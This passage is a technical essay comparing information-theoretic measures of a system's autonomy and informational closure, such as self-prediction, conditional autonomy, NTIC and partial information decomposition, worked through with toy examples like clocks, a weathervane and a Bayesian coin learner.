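If each side follows the other, there is no fact about which of them produces the alternation. The system's next state depends on the environment's present state, which depended on the system's previous state. The system therefore determines its own state two steps later, but only through the environment, and the environment likewise determines its own through the system. A* credits the system with the whole loop, while A credits it with none. The 2008 article leaves this ambiguity open for observed correlations, and its causal measure is meant to resolve it.

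### Noise and remembered noise

The coin-tossing machine scores zero, even though a system that acts at random is hard to predict from outside. A is the difference between how uncertain the result of a step is to an observer who knows only the environment and how uncertain it is to one who knows the present states of both the system and the environment. A coin toss during the step is equally uncertain to both observers, so it cancels out.

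However, this argument applies only to randomness that arises during the step. Suppose the alternating clock has a one-in-ten chance of standing still at each step, and we start it in perfect agreement with the environment. At the first step, an observer who sees only the environment has h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the clock's next state, and so does an observer who sees both, so A = 0. The slips accumulate, so after a long time the clock agrees with the environment only half the time, and an observer who sees only the environment has one bit of uncertainty. An observer who also sees the clock still has only 0.469 bits, so A has risen to 0.531 bits.

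A would have stayed at zero for a clock that never slips. By A, the bad clock is more autonomous than the good one, because its position preserves past slips that the environment has no record of. By A*, the bad clock is less autonomous, with 0.531 bits compared with 1 bit for the good clock. So A excludes new noise but fully counts old noise that the system's state has retained.

The original definition of A conditions on the environment's history as well as its present state. Larissa Albantakis points out in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that if the observer knows enough of this history, the system's state may add nothing except random noise that arose within the system.

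### Slowly changing objects

If an object never changes, its next state has zero entropy, so there is no uncertainty to remove and both A* and A are zero. At least for objects that never change, this answers another objection, that A* seems bound to be high for objects that hardly do anything, such as stones, because a stone today is a very good guide to the same stone tomorrow.

The objection does succeed against objects that change rarely. Take a rusty weathervane that can point only east or west. At each step there is a 0.5% chance of a gust from the east, which turns the vane to the east, and a 0.5% chance of a gust from the west, which turns it to the west. The rest of the time the air is calm and the vane stays where it is. Over the long run it points each way half the time, but it changes direction at only one step in two hundred. Its self-prediction is therefore

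A* = 1 − h(0.005) = 0.955 bits,

almost as much as the alternating clock's. A vane with sixteen positions that moved as rarely would score nearly 4 bits. Yet a weathervane is about as clear a case of heteronomy as one could find, since it never moves unless the wind moves it.

If the observer knows only the present wind, A is no better. The air is calm 99% of the time, and then only the vane's own state gives any information about where it points, so A = 0.99 bits. A falls only if the observer also knows the earlier winds. The most recent gust fixes the vane's direction, so the vane's own state adds information only when no gust occurred in the period the observer knows about. For a period of k steps, A = 0.99ᵏ bits, which is 0.37 bits for 100 steps and less than 0.01 bits for 500. The objection therefore holds against A* and against A with a short history, but not against A with a long one.

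A long history also removes credit that many people would want a system to keep. Albantakis evolved small networks of on-off units in a computer simulation. The networks had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. In one condition the meaning of the symbols was fixed. In the other two it changed from trial to trial, so a network did best if it worked out the meaning and remembered it. She ran the evolution 50 times in each condition and analysed the networks that completed every training path: all 50 with fixed symbols, 31 with two variable symbols, and 16 with four.

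Albantakis then computed A, using a network's last four sensor readings in place of the environment. A was close to zero when the symbols had a fixed meaning and about 1 bit when the meaning varied, and it differed very little between networks in the same condition. With two symbols, this bit probably stores which one means "left" in the current trial. But the network got that information from its environment, and she notes that A might fall to zero if the calculation included more of the past.

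Like the weathervane, the network carries a trace of something that happened to it earlier. The network uses its trace to choose its turns and the vane doesn't use its trace at all, but neither A nor A* depends on how a stored state is used. If the history is long enough that the vane gets no credit, the network may get none either. Albantakis concludes that discounting memory may make sense when assessing some aspects of autonomy, but not altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

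Her results for A* also support part of the objection about inert objects. Across the evolved networks, A* had a correlation of 0.99 with the entropy of the network's states. For these deterministic networks, A* mostly measures how many different states they pass through and how evenly. A high value may mean that a system governs itself, but it may equally mean just that the system moves through many states in an orderly way.

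### The test cases of 2008

The 2008 article evaluates its measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and a model of autopoiesis. Bertschinger's 2009 research summary, also titled *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. We would expect this from the definitions, because A can be positive only if the system's state carries forward something that the environment doesn't reveal.

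We specify in advance which variables belong to an automaton, but with a glider we have to decide. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that passes through four arrangements and then returns to the first, one cell further along a diagonal. Suppose we count the moving pattern as the system, ignore its position, and treat the four arrangements as equally likely. On an otherwise empty board, the present arrangement determines the next, so A* is 2 bits. The empty cells around the glider don't show which arrangement it is in, so A is also 2 bits.

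We could instead take a fixed block of cells as the system. The glider then enters the block, crosses it and leaves. The neighbouring cells help to predict what the block will do, so the inflow is no longer zero. The rules of the game and the events on the board are the same in both descriptions.

The measure takes the system's boundary as given, but in the model of autopoiesis that Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974, the system produces its own boundary. Particles move on a grid, and a catalyst turns some of them into links. The links join into a chain that can close around the catalyst like a membrane. When links decay, new ones from inside fill the gaps.

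Ingel and colleagues give detailed results for an agent in an environment similar to one in the 2008 article. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid and earns a reward for reaching food, which appears in the corners. It receives a small penalty for every move, and the food may vanish before it arrives. They define the agent's state as the corner or corners it is heading for. They regard A* as the more suitable measure because the agent affects where the food will be, but they calculate both.

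Both measures rose for most of training and fell towards the end, as the agent approached the best possible behaviour. When food had only a 4% chance of vanishing at each step, the best policy was always to go after it. An observer could then tell from the food's location where the agent was heading, and the agent's own state added no information. This resembles the matched clock, except that the clock's A* stayed at 1 bit. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the agent's A* fell too because optimal policies are more restrictive and leave less room for autonomy than suboptimal ones.

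In the second experiment, the environment drives the agent, so A is the suitable measure. The agent must reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, but the environment hides the pattern in some repetitions. When the pattern was visible at least half the time, A made up a small part of the total I(next S; S,E). When it was hidden more often, the agent had to rely on its memory, and A made up most of the total. Here, learning the environment well increased the agent's share of the credit, because the environment's present state no longer showed the observer what the agent had learned.

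### Seth's measure based on Granger causality

The neuroscientist Anil Seth developed a measure that requires much less data. It builds on Granger causality, a method from economics in which one variable "causes" another if the first variable's past improves predictions of the second's future. *Measuring Autonomy by Multivariate Autoregressive Modelling* (Seth, 2007) applies this idea to a variable's own past. A variable is autonomous to the extent that its past helps predict its future beyond what external variables predict.

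To calculate this G-autonomy, we first fit a linear model that predicts the system's next state from the past of the environment alone, and we call the variance of its errors V₁. We then add the system's own past to the model and call the new error variance V₂. The measure is

G-autonomy = ln(V₁/V₂).

The measure is zero if including the system's past makes no difference to the prediction errors, and it increases as the model that includes this past improves on the one that doesn't. It only requires fitting the coefficients of two linear models, so there is no need to estimate the probability of every combination of states. However, a linear model can miss nonlinear dependencies.

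The comparison between the two models is the same as in A, with complete histories in place of present states. Barnett, Barrett and Seth, in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved a corresponding result for influence from outside. Transfer entropy is the inflow nC, usually calculated with histories, and for variables that follow a bell curve it provides the same information as Granger causality. The same reasoning works for autonomy. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance V is ½ log₂(2πeV), so subtracting the entropy of the second model's errors from that of the first gives

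A = ½ log₂(V₁/V₂).

For Gaussian variables, G-autonomy is therefore A in different units and has the same weaknesses. Suppose a system keeps 80% of its present value at each step and receives a random push from the environment and some random noise of its own, both fresh at every step. An observer who knows all the past pushes can subtract their effects. This leaves the system's own accumulated noise, whose variance is 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78 times that of the noise from a single step. If the observer also knows the system's past, only the noise from the current step remains. So V₁/V₂ = 2.78, G-autonomy is 1.02, and A is 0.74 bits.

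This calculation doesn't depend on the strength of the pushes. If the pushes are typically a thousand times larger than the noise, the environment accounts for practically all of the system's movement, but A is still 0.74 bits. The inflow does depend on their strength, and in this case it is about 10 bits. Reporting A or G-autonomy alone as a measure of how far a system governs itself would therefore be misleading.

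G-autonomy also assigns no autonomy to the alternating clock. A linear model fitted to the record of one clock soon captures the fixed relation between clock and environment, whether their states always match or always differ. The environment's past then predicts the clock without error, so adding the clock's own past can't improve the prediction.

Seth's original measure describes a single variable, but most systems take several variables to describe. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) argue for a new formulation of the measure in a paper on generalized variance, which expresses the joint spread of several variables as one number.

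*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) applies G-autonomy to a simulated model of predation and finds that evolutionary adaptation increases it. In the grid world, by contrast, the agent became less autonomous at the end of training, as its behaviour approached the optimum. The two results are compatible because agents can adapt in different ways. If an agent adapts by going wherever the visible food is, it becomes easier to predict from its environment. If it instead relies more on its own past, as Ingel's agents did when the pattern was hidden, an observer has more reason to look at the agent itself.

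## Informational closure through modelling the environment

An agent that relies on its own past needs less information from its environment, and in the limiting case it needs none. Its information inflow, nC, is then zero and the agent is informationally closed, meaning that once we know its present state, knowing about the environment doesn't help us predict its next state.

### Closure with and without information about the environment

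A system can most easily be informationally closed by being isolated from its environment. The second clock by the harbour, with three marks on its dial, has no relation to the tide, so knowing the tide doesn't help predict the position of its hand. Chang, Biehl and colleagues call closure trivial when the system and environment are entirely independent in this way (*Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, 2020).

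The tide clock is also closed, but not trivially, because its I(next S; E) is 2 bits, while the second clock's is zero. A system can therefore contain a lot of information about its environment even when the environment provides no further information about the system's next state.

Chang and colleagues write the condition for trivial closure as I(next S; E) = 0, which is too weak to guarantee closure. Suppose someone flips a light switch whenever a fair coin lands heads. If we don't know whether the light is on now, seeing the coin doesn't help us predict whether it will be on next, so I(next S; E) is zero. But if we know the light's current state, we can predict the next one exactly from the coin, so the inflow of information is one bit and the switch isn't closed. Closure follows only if the system's whole sequence of states is independent of the environment.

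Nor does closure require that the environment has no effect on the system. It only requires, as Krakauer and colleagues put it, that the system's own state predicts whatever effects there are. They also prove that the past of a closed system is of no further use for prediction, because its present state already contains everything relevant. In the step-by-step picture, the present states of system and environment together determine the probabilities of the system's next state, so adding the system's previous state to them changes nothing. The chain rule then gives

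nC = I(next S; previous S|S) + I(next S; E|S, previous S).

Neither term can be negative, so if the inflow is zero, both terms are zero. An observer with a record of the system alone can therefore sometimes show that it isn't closed. If older states improve the prediction, some information must be reaching the system through the environment. The converse fails, since a system that copies a fair coin at every step has an inflow of 1 bit, but its older states don't help predict the next one.

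### What raises NTIC

Non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) distinguishes the tide clock from the second clock. We can calculate it in two ways, which are equal because A* + nC = A + I(next S; E):

NTIC = A* − A = I(next S; E) − nC.

The tide clock has an NTIC of 2 − 0 = 2 bits, whichever way it is calculated. The second clock has an NTIC of 0 bits, calculated as either 1.58 − 1.58 or 0 − 0. The light switch has an NTIC of −1 bit, because its next state can't be predicted at all from the coin or the switch's current state alone, but can be predicted perfectly from both together.

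A third form of the same quantity helps to explain what NTIC has to do with modelling:

NTIC = I(S; E) − I(S; E|next S).

The subtracted term can't be negative, so NTIC is never larger than I(S; E), the information that the system's present state carries about the environment's present state. If a system has 2 bits of NTIC, its present state must carry at least 2 bits about its surroundings, whatever it is made of and whether or not anyone can find a representation inside it. But a system can carry information about its environment and still have zero NTIC, as when its present state matches the environment perfectly but a coin toss decides its next state.

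Chang and colleagues note that maximising NTIC means making self-prediction (A*) large and conditional autonomy (A) small. NTIC can't exceed the entropy of the system's next state, and it reaches that limit only if the next state can be predicted perfectly from the present one and A is zero, its lowest possible value.

For the alternating clock that agrees with its environment with probability q, NTIC is 1 − h(q). As q rises from 0.5 to 1, NTIC rises by exactly as much as A falls. At q = 1, the clock has no autonomy if A measures autonomy, but if NTIC measures how well a system has captured the regularities of its environment, the clock scores as high as a two-state system can. The two measures differ only in whether they count the information that the clock and its environment share (the redundancy).

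NTIC can also rise without A falling. If we divide both the tide and the clock's dial into eight states instead of four, NTIC rises from 2 to 3 bits and A remains zero. A low A also doesn't guarantee a high NTIC. For the system that copies a fair coin, A and A* are both zero, so NTIC is zero too.

### Modelling, copying and controlling

A system can reach non-trivial closure by modelling its environment. Its next state then depends on its own present state, and its internal sequence stays synchronized with events outside. The tide clock is a minimal example, since someone else synchronized it.

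A system can also be closed because it copies something predictable. Chang and colleagues call this passive adaptation, and trace the distinction between it and modelling to the 2006 paper by Bertschinger and his co-authors. Suppose a lamp alternates between on and off, and a system always copies the lamp's previous state. Like the follower, this system only passes on a regularity from outside, but its inflow is zero, and only because the lamp is predictable from its own past.

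Copying works less well when the sensor makes mistakes. If the system reads the alternating lamp correctly nine times in ten, its record alternates only 82% of the time, because two successive readings alternate only if both are right or both are wrong. A* is then 1 − h(0.18) = 0.32 bits, and the inflow is 0.21 bits. A system that has inferred the lamp's rhythm from many readings and then keeps time by itself has an A* of 1 bit and no inflow. This illustrates Chang and colleagues' claim that modelling can produce a higher NTIC than copying whenever the environment is more predictable than observations of it.

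The observations may also be accurate but incomplete. If the lamp stays on for two steps and off for two, a system that copies only the latest signal has an A* of zero, because "on" is followed by "on" half the time and by "off" the other half. The inflow is 1 bit and NTIC is zero. A system that stores the last two signals passes through on-on, on-off, off-off and off-on in a fixed order, so A* is 2 bits, the inflow is zero and NTIC is 2 bits. This system only stores its input, but its four states correspond exactly to the four phases of the lamp, so it is hard to say whether it copies the lamp or models it.

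Finally, a system may be closed because it controls its environment. A cook picks one of four dishes at random every evening, writes it on a blackboard and cooks whatever is written there the next morning. The board affects what she cooks, but as long as she remembers what she wrote, she learns nothing new by reading it. Her memory predicts the dish perfectly, so A* is 2 bits and the inflow is zero. Anyone who reads the board can also predict the dish perfectly, so A is zero and NTIC is 2 bits. If a waiter secretly changes the dish on the board on one evening in ten, choosing among the other three at random, the inflow rises to 0.63 bits and NTIC drops to 1.37 bits.

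| System | A*, in bits | nC, in bits | A, in bits | NTIC, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clock | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Tide clock | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Copy of a fair coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of an alternating lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same copy with a 90% sensor | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Cook with a blackboard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Light switch flipped by a coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

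The tide clock and the cook have identical values in every column, although the clock has no effect on the tide and the cook decides what is on the board. For the same reason, we can't distinguish a model from a copy by looking at the values. We need an intervention to do that.

Bertschinger and his co-authors also used simulation in the 2006 paper. According to Biehl and Kanai, they optimised the rule by which a system moves to its next state in response to its observations, with NTIC as the objective. *Autonomy and closure*, the abstract of a talk by Bertschinger, also describes simulations of simple finite-state automata, which he used to illustrate closure, autonomy and the close relation between them.

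Optimising for NTIC doesn't by itself favour models over copies. With the alternating lamp and a two-state system, the rules "copy the lamp", "do the opposite of the lamp" and "switch at every step" all reach 1 bit, the maximum for two states. The last rule does so only if the system always starts in the same relation to the lamp. A model has an advantage only if the task hides part of the environment or makes the observations unreliable, as in the examples with the faulty sensor and the slower lamp.

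### An ideal learner

Biehl and Kanai took a system that certainly has a model and calculated its NTIC, rather than searching for systems with a high NTIC. They describe this as a sanity check, because a general criterion for modelling should at least recognise a system that contains an explicit model.

In the simplest version, someone tosses the same coin repeatedly, and a learner estimates how often it lands heads. (Biehl and Kanai allow any finite number of outcomes.) A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible bias of the coin and revises these probabilities after each toss. If the initial probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, the learner can do this by keeping one number for heads and one for tails, and adding 1 to the matching number after each toss. If both numbers start at 1 and seven of the first ten tosses land heads, the numbers become 8 and 4, and the learner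 expects heads on the next toss with probability 8/12, or about 0.67.

A mechanical counter built without any thought of probability would go through exactly the same states. Biehl and Kanai accept this and regard the learner's beliefs as an interpretation of the counter. Calculating NTIC requires only the counter's states and the tosses, not that interpretation.

They treat the entire record of tosses as the environment. The record and the starting numbers fix the count, so the record removes all uncertainty about the count, and the mutual information between them is H(count). To find the inflow, they assume that the coin's bias is fixed and already included in the probabilities. The old count then doesn't help to predict the next toss, and comparing the old count with the new one shows how that toss landed. The inflow is therefore the full entropy of one toss, and

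NTIC = H(count) − H(one sample).

After one toss of a fair coin, both entropies are 1 bit, and NTIC is zero. After two tosses, the number of heads is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the entropy of the count is 1.5 bits and NTIC is 0.5 bits. As the tosses continue, more counts become possible, and NTIC grows without limit. But the inflow stays at 1 bit, so the learner never becomes closed.

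Biehl and Kanai don't calculate conditional autonomy (A), but its value follows from their setup. Someone who knows all the tosses and the starting numbers can work out an ideal learner's next count without looking at the learner, so A is zero throughout. Since NTIC is A* − A, the learner's A*, which measures self-prediction, equals its NTIC and also grows without limit.

For large numbers of tosses n, NTIC with a fair coin is close to ½ log₂ n, so it rises by one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples. Quadrupling the tosses also halves the typical error in the learner's estimate of the bias, so in this example each extra bit of NTIC corresponds to a doubling of the model's precision. However, much of the self-prediction arises simply because the count of heads changes by at most one per toss. If the learner has counted 5,000 heads, the next count will be 5,000 or 5,001, and a turnstile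 counter is predictable in the same way.

Biehl and Kanai also calculate NTIC for an environment that includes only the latest toss, and the values are completely different. This one-step NTIC equals the average logarithm of the share of all tosses so far that landed the same way as the latest one. A share is never greater than 1, so this NTIC is never positive.

| Tosses | H(count) | nC | A* (also NTIC, whole record) | NTIC, latest toss only | A, latest toss only |
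|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 1 | 1.71 | −0.92 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 4.37 | 1 | 3.37 | −0.99 | 4.36 |

All values except the number of tosses are in bits. After 100 tosses, the learner's A is zero if the environment includes the whole record and 4.36 bits if it includes only the latest toss. As with the rusty weathervane, A is high in the second case because the system's state retains information about events that the observer has missed.

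Biehl and Kanai conclude that NTIC passes their check, because it increases as the learner's model improves. But in their results, NTIC doesn't depend on the learner's starting numbers, although these determine how much it learns. A learner that starts with 1 and 1 raises its expectation of heads from 0.5 to 0.67 after a single head. A learner that starts with 1,000 and 1,000, as if it had already seen thousands of tosses, raises it only to 0.5002. Both learners have the same NTIC after every toss. Biehl and Kanai had hoped that single-step NTIC might indicate how much a learner gains from an observation, but found that in general it can't, partly for this reason.

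A two-headed coin poses a more serious problem. The learner that started with 1 and 1 expects heads with probability 0.92 after ten tosses, and its estimate moves closer to the true value of 1 with every further toss. But the count has no entropy, because anyone who knows the coin has two heads knows in advance what the count will be. NTIC is therefore zero at every step, and a test for modelling based on it would miss this learner.

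The constant inflow is also hard to reconcile with the 2006 paper's starting assumption that cognitive systems reduce the inflow by modelling their environment. This learner has a model but doesn't reduce the inflow at all. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the inflow is 0.469 bits at the first toss, when the learner has seen nothing, and stays there. The unpredictability of a fair coin might explain the constant inflow in that case, but this coin is partly predictable.

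This is because the probabilities in the calculation already include the coin's true bias, so the count can't add anything to them. If the coin instead comes from a bag in which every bias is equally common, and the probabilities reflect this uncertainty, the count does help to predict the next toss. The inflow is 1 bit at the first toss, 0.92 bits at the second and 0.78 bits at the eleventh, and it approaches 0.72 bits, the average entropy of a toss when the bias is known. Calculated this way, the learner's model does reduce the inflow, and the rest is due to chance, which learning can't remove.

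The same change solves the problem of the two-headed coin. If the bag contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, the first toss shows which kind the learner has. From the second toss onwards, the learner's count predicts every toss, so the inflow is zero, NTIC is 1 bit, and the learner is closed.

### Self-control, individuality and consciousness

According to Biehl and Kanai, *Measuring Autonomy for Life-Like AI* (Vakhrameev, Aguilera and colleagues, 2020) divides autonomy into self-organization and self-control and proposes NTIC as a measure of self-control. By this measure, the tide clock has 2 bits of self-control and the second clock has none, which reverses their ranking by A. Neither ranking is easy to defend, because the two clocks run in the same way. The system that copies an alternating lamp would also have 1 bit of self-control, even though the lamp controls it.

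Krakauer and colleagues looked for a way to identify biological individuals. In a 2014 preprint, they expect an organism to have a high A and a colony to have a high NTIC, reasoning that individual and environment have complex synergistic relationships in a colony. But synergy lowers NTIC, as in the light switch example, and the same preprint describes cases where A* is smaller than A as synergistic. So if a colony has a high NTIC, it must be because the colony and its surroundings carry much of the same information.

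Chang and colleagues propose NTIC as a measure of consciousness. On their theory, a process is conscious if it is informationally closed with respect to the whole universe and has a positive NTIC with respect to its environment. Closure here means that once the current state of the process is known, nothing else, including the state of its microscopic parts, improves a prediction of its next state. Such a process is usually coarse-grained, meaning that each of its states groups together many microscopic states, as a firing rate summarises many individual nerve impulses. The theory identifies the content of consciousness with the state of the process, and the level of consciousness with its NTIC.

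They infer that complex systems in complex environments can reach higher levels of consciousness, because they have more to predict and encode. But the definition sets no minimum level and doesn't require the system to be alive or have a brain. An ideal tide clock meets both conditions. The position of its hand determines the next position, whatever the individual atoms of the mechanism are doing, and that position shares 2 bits of information with the tide, so on this theory the clock would be conscious at a level of 2 bits.

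## Splitting shared information from joint effects

An NTIC of zero is ambiguous because NTIC is a difference. The second clock scores zero because it has nothing in common with the tide, but a system would also score zero if it shared 1 bit with its environment and another bit depended on the two together. The same ambiguity arises in McGill's interaction information (1954), also called co-information, which for these three variables equals NTIC, apart from a reversed sign in some versions. Interaction information can be negative, which is hard to interpret. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) traced the negative values to the mixing of two relationships and proposed partial information decomposition to separate them.

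### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

If Anna and Ben both report the result of the same coin flip, their reports are redundant, because a listener can learn the result from either one. If Ben instead reports only whether two coins match, his report is synergistic with a look at the second coin, because the listener needs both to work out how the first coin landed. A source can also carry unique information, which the other source lacks.

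Here the two sources are the present states of system and environment, and the target is the system's next state. What the sources reveal about the target then has four parts: U(S), unique to the system; U(E), unique to the environment; R, redundant; and Syn, synergistic. They satisfy three equations:

I(next S; S,E) = U(S) + U(E) + R + Syn

I(next S; S) = U(S) + R

I(next S; E) = U(E) + R

An observer who looks only at the system gets its unique information and the redundant part, but misses the synergistic part, which requires both states. Subtracting the second and third equations from the first gives nC and A, so all the earlier measures are sums or differences of these parts:

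- A* = U(S) + R
- A = U(S) + Syn
- nC = U(E) + Syn
- NTIC = R − Syn

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so in general we need a separate definition of redundancy. But if no part can be negative, we can sometimes do without one. Whenever A*, A, nC or I(next S; E) is zero, both of its parts must be zero, and the equations then determine the other two. This is the case in all the examples so far.

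| System | U(S), in bits | U(E), in bits | R, in bits | Syn, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clock | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of a fair coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tide clock | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Light switch flipped by a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternating clock, q = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating clock, q = 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Alternating clock, q = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last three rows, information moves from U(S) to R as the clock matches its environment more closely. A* doesn't change because it includes both parts, while A falls because it includes only U(S). The two measures therefore differ in whether they count information that the environment also carries as the system's own.

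The decomposition doesn't settle that dispute. The copy of an alternating lamp and the perfectly matched clock both have 1 bit of redundancy, although the lamp drives the copy and nothing outside drives the clock. R measures the information that an observer could get from either source, regardless of why the two sources match.

Redundancy doesn't require system and environment to be correlated. Suppose a campfire is burning or out with equal probability, the weather is independently wet or dry with equal probability, and the fire will be burning at the next step only if it is burning now and the weather is dry. Seeing either that it is raining or that the fire is already out is enough to know that the fire will be out at the next step. A* and I(next S; E) are both 0.311 bits, and on the most widely discussed definitions all of this information is redundant, with 0.5 bits of synergy. *The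 mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) calls this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from how the sources produce the target. The fire has no information about the weather, so a positive R is not by itself evidence that a system models its environment. NTIC, which is −0.19 bits here, is safer in this respect because it can be positive only if system and environment are correlated.

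### The exclusive-or

The light switch is an exclusive-or, the standard example of synergy. If 1 stands for "on" and "heads", and 0 for "off" and "tails", the next state is 1 exactly when the two present values differ. We assume these values are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Light now (S) | Coin (E) | Light next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

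Of the two rows where the light is off now, one has it off next and the other has it on. The next state is split the same way for any other single value of the light or the coin, so neither alone helps predict it. This gives the values found earlier, A* = 0, A = 1, nC = 1 and NTIC = 0 − 1 = −1.

The single bit of synergy appears in full in both A, as the system's contribution to its own future, and nC, as information flowing in from outside. It can appear in both because each measures what one source adds once the observer knows the other. A high A therefore doesn't mean that the environment has little influence.

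It is unclear whether synergy should count as autonomy, a problem Ingel and colleagues call the synergy dilemma. Predicting the light requires looking at the light itself, which seems to be evidence of its autonomy, but it also requires looking at the coin. They suspect that autonomy has more to do with the information that only the system provides, and suggest that U(S) might be a better measure than A where the environment drives the agent. Where the agent drives its environment, they suggest that R might be better than A*. They leave both questions open.

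U(S) removes the light switch's score, which is an improvement if we think a switch flipped by coin tosses doesn't govern itself. The tide clock's U(S) is still zero, because its A is zero. R restores the tide clock's 2 bits but also gives 1 bit to the copy of the alternating lamp.

### Organisms, colonies and vortices

A footnote in the 2014 preprint on individuality by Krakauer and colleagues mentioned that a finer decomposition would resolve the ambiguity about what to attribute to which side. In the 2020 version, Krakauer and colleagues use that decomposition, drop the earlier remark that linked a colony's high NTIC to synergy, and define three forms of individuality:

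- Organismal individuality is A*. A well-adapted organism shares much information with its environment, through evolution or learning, and holds private information as well.
- Colonial individuality is A. They have in mind microbes that share little information with their environment but regulate themselves by interacting with it.
- Environmentally determined individuality is nC. Their example is a vortex that temperature gradients produce in a fluid.

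The colony has therefore moved from NTIC, which synergy lowers, to A, which synergy raises. NTIC becomes "environmental coding", which compares what a system has innately encoded about its environment with what it must encode through continuing interaction. They summarise this as nature versus nurture.

The formulas don't guarantee the properties that these names imply. The light switch has 1 bit as a colonial individual and 0 as an organismal one, while the tide clock has 0 bits as a colonial individual and 2 as an organismal one. The copy of an alternating lamp has an nC of zero even though it follows the lamp at every step, which contradicts Krakauer and colleagues' statement that a system with minimal nC is completely insensitive to its environment.

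Their worked example shows how the forms shade into each other. System and environment each have two states, +1 and −1. Leaving out a constant bias, the system's next state is +1 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2(αS + βE + γSE))),

where α is the influence of the system's own state, β that of the environment and γ that of the two combined. If γ is large and the other two are zero, the next state is almost always the product of S and E. Apart from the labels, this is the exclusive-or. With a random environment, A and nC are then both close to 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues find that the two become almost indistinguishable at high γ, as we would expect, since synergy belongs to both.

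They also try an environment with memory, which keeps its state in about 98.2% of steps. When β is large and γ small, A* is high, while A and nC are low. They interpret this as a system that has adapted, so that information that used to flow in from outside is now internal. But in the extreme case, β is so large that the system just copies the environment, and A* is 0.87 bits, nC is 0.13 bits and A is zero. By A*, this system is highly autonomous, yet it has no dynamics of its own, and its next state resembles its present one only because the environment rarely changes.

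Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) have since applied the organismal measure, A*, to ecology in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*. They simulated species that evolve together, with 10,000 runs of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate. They then calculated how well the past population of a group of species predicts its future population, and adjusted the score for group size. At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species scored highest. Between about 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above 0.05 no stable populations formed. Because A* includes redundancy, a group might score well merely by mirroring the species around it, but Rajpal and colleagues report that measures that account for the group's environment also show the higher-order organisation.

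### No agreed measure of redundancy

When the equations don't determine the four parts, their values depend on how we define redundancy. If no part may be negative, R must be at least the larger of zero and NTIC, and at most the smaller of A* and I(next S; E). This range is sometimes wide.

A system stores the previous two tosses of a fair coin, and its environment is the current toss. At the next step, the system drops the older stored toss and adds the current one. Its present state determines half of its next state, and the current toss determines the other half, so A*, A, nC and I(next S; E) are all 1 bit. NTIC is zero, and R could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

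To define redundancy, Williams and Beer calculate how much each source reduces the surprise of each possible result on average. They take the smaller reduction for each result, then average over all results. Each of the four possible next states has a surprise of 2 bits. Knowing either the system's present state or the current toss reduces this by 1 bit, so R is 1 bit.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected to this definition because they wanted redundancy to mean that both sources carry the same information. In the case they discussed, the target is a copy of two independent fair bits, and the definition again gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the sources share no information. Harder and colleagues proposed that when the target copies its two sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources, which is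 zero here.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, get the same value from a different definition, one based on decisions. Four of the five had also written *Autonomy* (2008). Suppose Alice sees only the system, Bob sees only the environment, and each bets on the system's next state. Alice has unique information if she can do better than Bob on some bet. With the stored tosses, Alice always wins a bet on the earlier toss in the next state, while Bob wins it half the time. For the later toss, the reverse is true, so each has 1 bit of unique information. With the tide clock, they do equally well on every bet, so neither has any.

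| Definition of redundancy | U(S), in bits | U(E), in bits | R, in bits | Syn, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two definitions thus give values at opposite ends of the permitted range. If we measured autonomy by U(S), the system would have either 0 bits or 1 bit, depending on the definition.

Most people find zero shared information the more natural answer here, but there are arguments against it. If we renamed the four results A, B, C and D, the target would no longer be recognizable as a copy of two bits. Also, when both bits are 0, each source alone rules out the result in which both are 1, so the sources do have something in common. *On extractable shared information* (2017) cites a game-theoretic argument that independent sources can share some information, but notes that a whole bit seems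 too much.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and find no consensus. A better formula can't resolve all of the disagreement. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition for three or more sources can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and Harder's condition while keeping every part non-negative. Some later proposals accept negative parts and interpret them as misinformation, but then the rule that determined the parts for the clocks and the exclusive-or no longer applies.

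The known conflicts are milder here because there are only two sources, the system and the environment. According to Liardi and colleagues, keeping the original axioms then requires giving up only one of the properties they examined, a chain rule for the target. Without that rule, if the system's next state has two components, we can't in general find the redundancy about the whole state by adding what the sources share about one component to what they share about the other.

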